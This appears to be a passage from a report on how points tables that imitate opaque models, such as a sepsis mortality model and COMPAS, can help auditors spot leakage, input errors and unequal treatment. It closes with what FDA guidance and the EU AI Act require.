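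### Designs that reduce errors

Shorter tables are safer because each item is another chance for error. On the Oxford charts, staff assigned all five sets of points correctly in 83.8% of the complete observation sets. If mistakes on different signs were independent, staff would have scored each sign correctly about 96.5% of the time. At that rate, they would get every item right on 90% of three-item tables but only 73% of nine-item tables. These figures are only a rough guide because errors actually cluster in sick patients.

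Yes-or-no items save the user from looking up a band, but they help only if the answer is clear. The physicians in Eindhoven made 42 errors on heart failure, a yes-or-no item, and three on the 65-to-74 age band. Age is easy because the record states it in one known place and nobody disputes it. A surrogate's builder choosing between two equally useful facts should therefore prefer the one that users can find and agree on.

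Equal weights remove another lookup, since the user only has to count. They also limit how much one missed item can change the total. On CHA2DS2-VASc, missing an earlier stroke lowers the score by two points, which alone can change the treatment class. The case for equal weights rests mostly on arithmetic, though, because none of these studies compared equal with unequal weights on the same patients.

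Printed bands spare users from remembering cut-offs, but they don't prevent mistakes. The children's charts had coloured bands for pulse and breathing rate, and staff still got 44.3% of the paper scores wrong or left them out. Christofidis and colleagues compared three chart layouts: one with a separate row for each sign's points, one with those rows grouped together, and one with no such rows, on which users went straight to the total. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people were fastest and made the fewest errors with no rows for individual points.

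That layout suits a busy ward better than an audit, because without the points for each item, a reviewer who finds a wrong total can't tell which row caused it. Clifton and colleagues suggest that an electronic chart could hide the earlier observations until the user has entered the new ones. This would keep the written points and might prevent the runs of habitual zeros.

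## What an auditor can and cannot check with a point score

A reviewer who has written down the points for every row can do more with them than confirm a total. Auditing an opaque model involves at least five tasks, and a points table that imitates the model helps with some much more than others:

| Task | What the auditor needs besides the table |
| --- | --- |
| Spot an input that the model shouldn't use | Medical knowledge, and access to the model to confirm the suspicion |
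| Check one decision | The patient's true facts and the model's output |
| Predict the effect of a changed fact | The model's output for the changed facts |
| Detect unequal treatment | Many cases, with each person's group |
| Certify that the model is safe to use | Patient outcomes, and evidence of what staff do with the model |

The first task takes no arithmetic. The auditor just reads the table.

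### Thirteen points for a short stay

Li and colleagues printed the table that Uni-ACS, their method for turning SHAP values into points, extracted from the gradient boosting model for the older sepsis records. It predicts death within 28 days of admission:

| Fact | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Hospital stay under 9 days | 13 |
| Red blood cells that vary widely in size (RDW of 15.5% or more) | 7 |
| Intensive care stay of 6 days or more | 6 |
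| Age 75 or over | 5 |
| Inotropes prescribed (drugs that support the heart) | 5 |
| At least one stay in intensive care | 5 |
| Lactate dehydrogenase of 208 or more | 3 |
| Haptoglobin below 158.8 | 3 |
| Phosphate of 3.45 or more | 2 |
| Albumin below 2.73 | 2 |

A short hospital stay earns the most points. But nobody knows on the day of admission how long a patient will stay, so a doctor can't fill in that row when a prediction would be most useful. Death also ends a stay, so a patient who dies in hospital on day 4 gets the 13 points because of the death the score is supposed to predict. Machine learning researchers call this leakage, meaning that the inputs contain information about the outcome.

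Leakage in the model is an inference from the table, and Li and colleagues don't discuss the possibility. They cite research in which *prolonged* hospital stays predicted bad outcomes in sepsis as a sign that their table agrees with clinical knowledge, but the table gives points for short stays.

The appendix supports the inference. The tables from the other three models also give points for short stays: 7 for 15.5 days or less (logistic regression), 5 for 7.7 days or less (random forest) and 1 for under 5 days (neural network). A quirk of one model is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern. Patients who died within 28 days had stayed 14.3 days on average, compared with 15.9 for the rest, a small difference but in the expected direction.

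There is a puzzle in those figures, though. If someone dies within 28 days of admission, the stay can't be longer than 28 days. Numbers between 0 and 28 with an average of 14.3 can't have a standard deviation above

$$\sqrt{14.3 \times (28 - 14.3)} \approx 14.0$$

Li and colleagues report 17.5, so some of these patients must have recorded stays of more than 28 days. Either the 28 days didn't start at admission or the data contain errors. This makes the leakage harder to identify precisely, and an auditor would need the developer's code to resolve it.

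An auditor cannot detect the problem from the model's high AUROC, because the held-out test patients had also finished their stays and leakage would help the model on them as much as in training. Leakage may also explain part of the extracted score's lead over the classical score and the directly optimised one, neither of which has a row for length of stay.

The row would cause trouble at the bedside. For example, an 80-year-old woman might be on inotropes with an RDW of 16%, have been in intensive care since arriving, and earn no points from her other tests. If the hospital's software enters the length of her stay so far, she has 41 points on day 8, which means a risk between 50% and 60%. On day 9, she loses 13 points and her risk drops to between 20% and 30%, although only the length of her stay has changed.

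An auditor can also find smaller mistakes by hand. The points add up to at most 51, but the list of risks goes up to 54, so no patient can reach its top two entries (80% and 90%). Li and colleagues give 3 points for albumin above 2.73 in their discussion, but 2 points for albumin below 2.73 in their table.

To confirm the leakage, the auditor should run the model twice on the same patients, changing only the length of stay, and ask the developer to retrain it without that input. A table with no suspicious rows would be much weaker evidence that the model has no leakage. This table has room for only ten facts, so a leak through the model's eleventh most important input wouldn't appear in it.

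### Checking one decision

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, describe Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. He noticed the wrong input only afterwards, and couldn't get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the mistake had affected the score. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) lists the difficulty of ensuring that inputs are correct among the main problems with such secret models.

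A points table that imitated COMPAS would have helped Rodríguez challenge his score. If the table gave 3 points for the wrong answer and put him 1 point over the cut-off, he would have had a strong argument for making the company rerun the score. The table still wouldn't have proved that the error changed his COMPAS result, because COMPAS might weigh that answer differently.

A short table also doesn't help if nobody checks it. Rudin and colleagues describe a California defendant with a long criminal record, which someone mistyped when calculating a simple, transparent score. The court released the defendant, who murdered a bystander before the trial.

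The table estimates how the model's output would change if a fact about the patient changed, not what would happen to the patient. Li and colleagues suggest that clinicians might use the albumin cut-off to identify low albumin as a cause of bad outcomes, and treat it to reduce the risk. The table can't support that, because a change that lowers the score doesn't necessarily help the patient. For example, keeping everyone in hospital until day 9 would take 13 points off their scores, whether or not the longer stay did them any good.

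### Two attempts to reconstruct COMPAS

Often the auditor can't run the model. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, assume the auditor has only a file of past cases with the model's scores, the real outcomes and some of the inputs. They train two transparent models on that file, a mimic that predicts the scores and another that predicts the outcomes. Both models add up one curve per input, so the auditor can subtract one model's curve from the other's for each input. Where the mimic's curve is higher, the opaque model seems to assign more risk than the outcomes justify.

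They first tried this on models they knew something about. One was a public point score that predicts whether someone stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the person's clothing. Using data from 126,457 stops, the mimic recovered these points and gave every other input 0. For a Chicago police score, they gave the mimic 16 inputs, and it gave weight only to the eight that the police say they use.

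COMPAS was much harder to mimic. The mimic's typical error (root mean square) was about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and a random forest did no better. If the scores were spread evenly, always guessing the average would give a typical error of 2.9, so the mimic captured only about half of the variation.

Tan and colleagues suspected that the file lacked important inputs, so they checked whether the mimic and the outcome model were wrong about the same people. This should tend to happen if COMPAS uses an input that helps to predict rearrest but isn't in the file. The correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other models they tested. Adding 3,000 more people to the mimic's training data hardly helped, which also suggests missing inputs rather than too few cases.

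The mimic and the outcome model agreed about the effect of earlier offences, but COMPAS appeared to rate African Americans and women as riskier than the outcomes justified, and white defendants and men as less risky. Tan and colleagues offer several possible explanations for such differences, including the missing inputs, and say they can't tell which is right without further tests.

Rudin and colleagues object to this approach. If age or race is correlated with questionnaire answers that aren't in the file, the effect of those answers will appear in the mimic as an effect of age or race. Their own method relies on the COMPAS documentation, which describes a weighted sum in which only age and age at first arrest can lower the score. People with no earlier arrests and no other risk factors should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age. On a plot of scores against age, the lower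 edge of the dots should show the effect of age alone.

That edge bends, although according to the documentation it should be a straight line. In the general version of COMPAS, the raw score falls by 0.056 for each year of age up to about 33, by 0.032 a year from there to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

They then subtracted the effect of age and tried to explain the remainder, but the criminal history data explained surprisingly little of it. Adding race to their best model reduced its typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506, which removes about 5% of the unexplained variation. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. But they had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, and they acknowledge that only the company could verify their reconstruction.

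So two careful audits of data from the same Florida county left the role of race unsettled. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) examined the role of race in another mimic, which predicted whether COMPAS would give someone a low score. That mimic can't settle the question either, because its AUROC was only 0.83. Given one person COMPAS scored low and one it didn't, it ranked them in the wrong order about one time in six. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici took a more promising approach. They considered all the models that approximate COMPAS well and looked for those that depend most and least on race. An auditor who lacks some of the inputs should likewise report the range across well-fitting models instead of a single set of points.

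### Looking for unequal treatment

A hospital that can run its own model doesn't have the problem of missing inputs. Tan and colleagues recommend including race and sex among the mimic's inputs even if the opaque model doesn't use them. Otherwise, any effect of race spreads across the inputs correlated with it and becomes harder to see.

A mimic that gives race no weight is weaker reassurance than it may seem that the model isn't biased by race. Suppose a model treats two racial groups differently only because it uses income. If the mimic includes both income and race, the income row will account for the whole difference and the race row will get 0 points.

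An auditor can make better use of the table by comparing each group's average points row by row. If 40% of one group and 25% of another get 2 points for heart failure, that row adds 2 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.3 points to the gap between their average totals. The differences across all rows add up to the whole gap. The auditor also has to check how closely the table matches the model in each group separately, because otherwise the gap may be weak evidence about the model.

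An auditor can know what causes a gap in error rates between groups and still not know whether it is fair. Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts rearrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else. It wrongly flagged African Americans about 10 percentage points more often than white people, largely because they were younger when assessed (a median age of 27 compared with 33). People can disagree about whether a court should use that rule, but they can all see that it relies only on age.

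### Sending disagreements for review

An auditor can also use a points table as a parallel check. Someone scores patients from their charts without seeing the model's output, and the hospital reviews every case where the score and the model give different classes.

Rudin and colleagues looked for people with serious records and very low COMPAS scores, and found, among others, a man with 40 earlier charges and the lowest possible score for violence. Questionnaire answers that the researchers couldn't see might explain a score that looks too high, but can't easily explain one that looks too low, because according to the documentation only the two age inputs lower the score. Rudin and colleagues suspect wrong or missing inputs, but couldn't confirm this for any of these people.

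The number of false alarms depends on both of the gaps. Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 patients, and wrong inputs have flipped the model's yes-or-no output for 10 of them. If the two kinds of error are independent, the two-gap formula gives these results:

| Fidelity | Execution accuracy | Faults caught (of 10) | False alarms | Reviews for each fault found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 95% | 8.6 | 139 | 17 |
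| 90% | 100% | 9.0 | 99 | 12 |
| 99% | 95% | 9.4 | 58 | 7 |
| 99% | 100% | 9.9 | 10 | 2 |

With the first row's figures, reviewers would do best to redo the sum first, which would clear about 45 of the 139 false alarms. They should then check the facts the model received against the chart, and rerun the model if any were wrong. The remaining cases are failures of fidelity and are worth keeping, because several similar ones may point to an interaction that the table lacks.

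Comparing the point score with the model's output can catch wrong inputs, software faults such as mixed-up units, and unannounced updates, which may show up as a sudden rise in disagreements. It misses any flaw that the table and the model share. The sepsis table and its source model both link a short stay to higher risk, so both could rate a patient who is about to go home on day 5 as high risk, and nobody would review the case. The comparison also misses errors in the patient's chart if the model uses the same wrong facts.

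### Why do the sum by hand?

A computer could run the surrogate on every patient overnight without arithmetic errors, so hand calculation may seem to contribute only mistakes.

Calculating the score by hand makes the check independent of the vendor's software. If one program supplies the inputs to both the model and the surrogate, and it looks for diabetes in the wrong field, both will be wrong and comparing them won't reveal the error. A reviewer with a printed table and the patient's chart doesn't rely on that program. A hospital could get the same independence by writing its own spreadsheet, but someone would still have to read the chart and enter the facts, which is most of the work. Adding eight small numbers by hand afterwards takes little extra time.

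Doing the sum by hand matters most to people who have no reason to trust either side's software. A judge or the patient's lawyer can redo the addition in court.

People make mistakes when they calculate scores by hand. In the example above, an error rate of 5% adds 40 false alarms, and error rates on real wards have often been higher. It therefore makes sense for a hospital to screen all patients with independent software and calculate scores by hand for a random sample and for disputed cases. Two people could score each disputed case separately.

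For the check to be independent, the auditor, not the vendor, must also choose the cases used to measure how closely the table matches the model. Otherwise the vendor could supply a table that looks more sensible than the model and test it only on cases where the two agree.

### Why a table can't certify a model

A single odd row, such as the 13 points for a short stay, can be a good reason to stop using a model until its developer explains that row. The table leaves out the model's other inputs and its interactions, so even ten sensible rows don't justify approving the model. Approval also depends on whether the model's predictions come true and whether patients do better when staff act on them, and even a score that imitated the model perfectly wouldn't show either.

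### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinicians' decisions doesn't count as a device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 29, 2026), recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and show clinicians the relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected values. These recommendations apply even to complex or proprietary software, but they don't require that a clinician be able to recompute the output.

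One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It fails the fourth criterion because clinicians can't tell which inputs it considers, which key variables influenced the recommendation, or whether the training data resemble their own patients. A points table could help with the first two problems. But if the table were only a surrogate, it would list the variables that determine its own score, so the developer would also have to show that it matched the software closely.

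The FDA believes software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency used to treat this limit as part of the third criterion. The law firm adds that the overall approach hasn't changed, and that it is still unclear when a decision counts as time-critical.

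The FDA's examples of devices include sepsis alarms and software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings to warn of deterioration. A faithful points table wouldn't exempt either, or a model that reads electrocardiograms or medical images. Such a model fails the first criterion however well the developer explains it.

### What the EU's AI Act asks for

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, detect anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also remain aware of automation bias, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises as too much trust in a system's outputs. Using a point score alongside the model could help overseers detect anomalies, and scoring patients before seeing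 the model's output would guard against automation bias, but Article 14 doesn't require either method.

Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people affected by a decision also have a right to ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role and of the main elements of the decision. This right covers only systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, credit and law enforcement, so it excludes a clinical model that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, adds that the right matters only where EU data protection law doesn't already provide one.

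The rows of a points table would be a convenient way to present the main elements of a decision. But before giving someone such an explanation, the organisation should check that the table and the model give the same result for that person. If they don't, the explanation gives reasons for a result the model didn't produce.

According to the National Law Review, an EU amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The law firm CMS gives August 2, 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For some of these products, the Commission may also limit requirements where product safety law already offers equal protection, and the amending text on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives it until August 2, 2027 to specify which ones.
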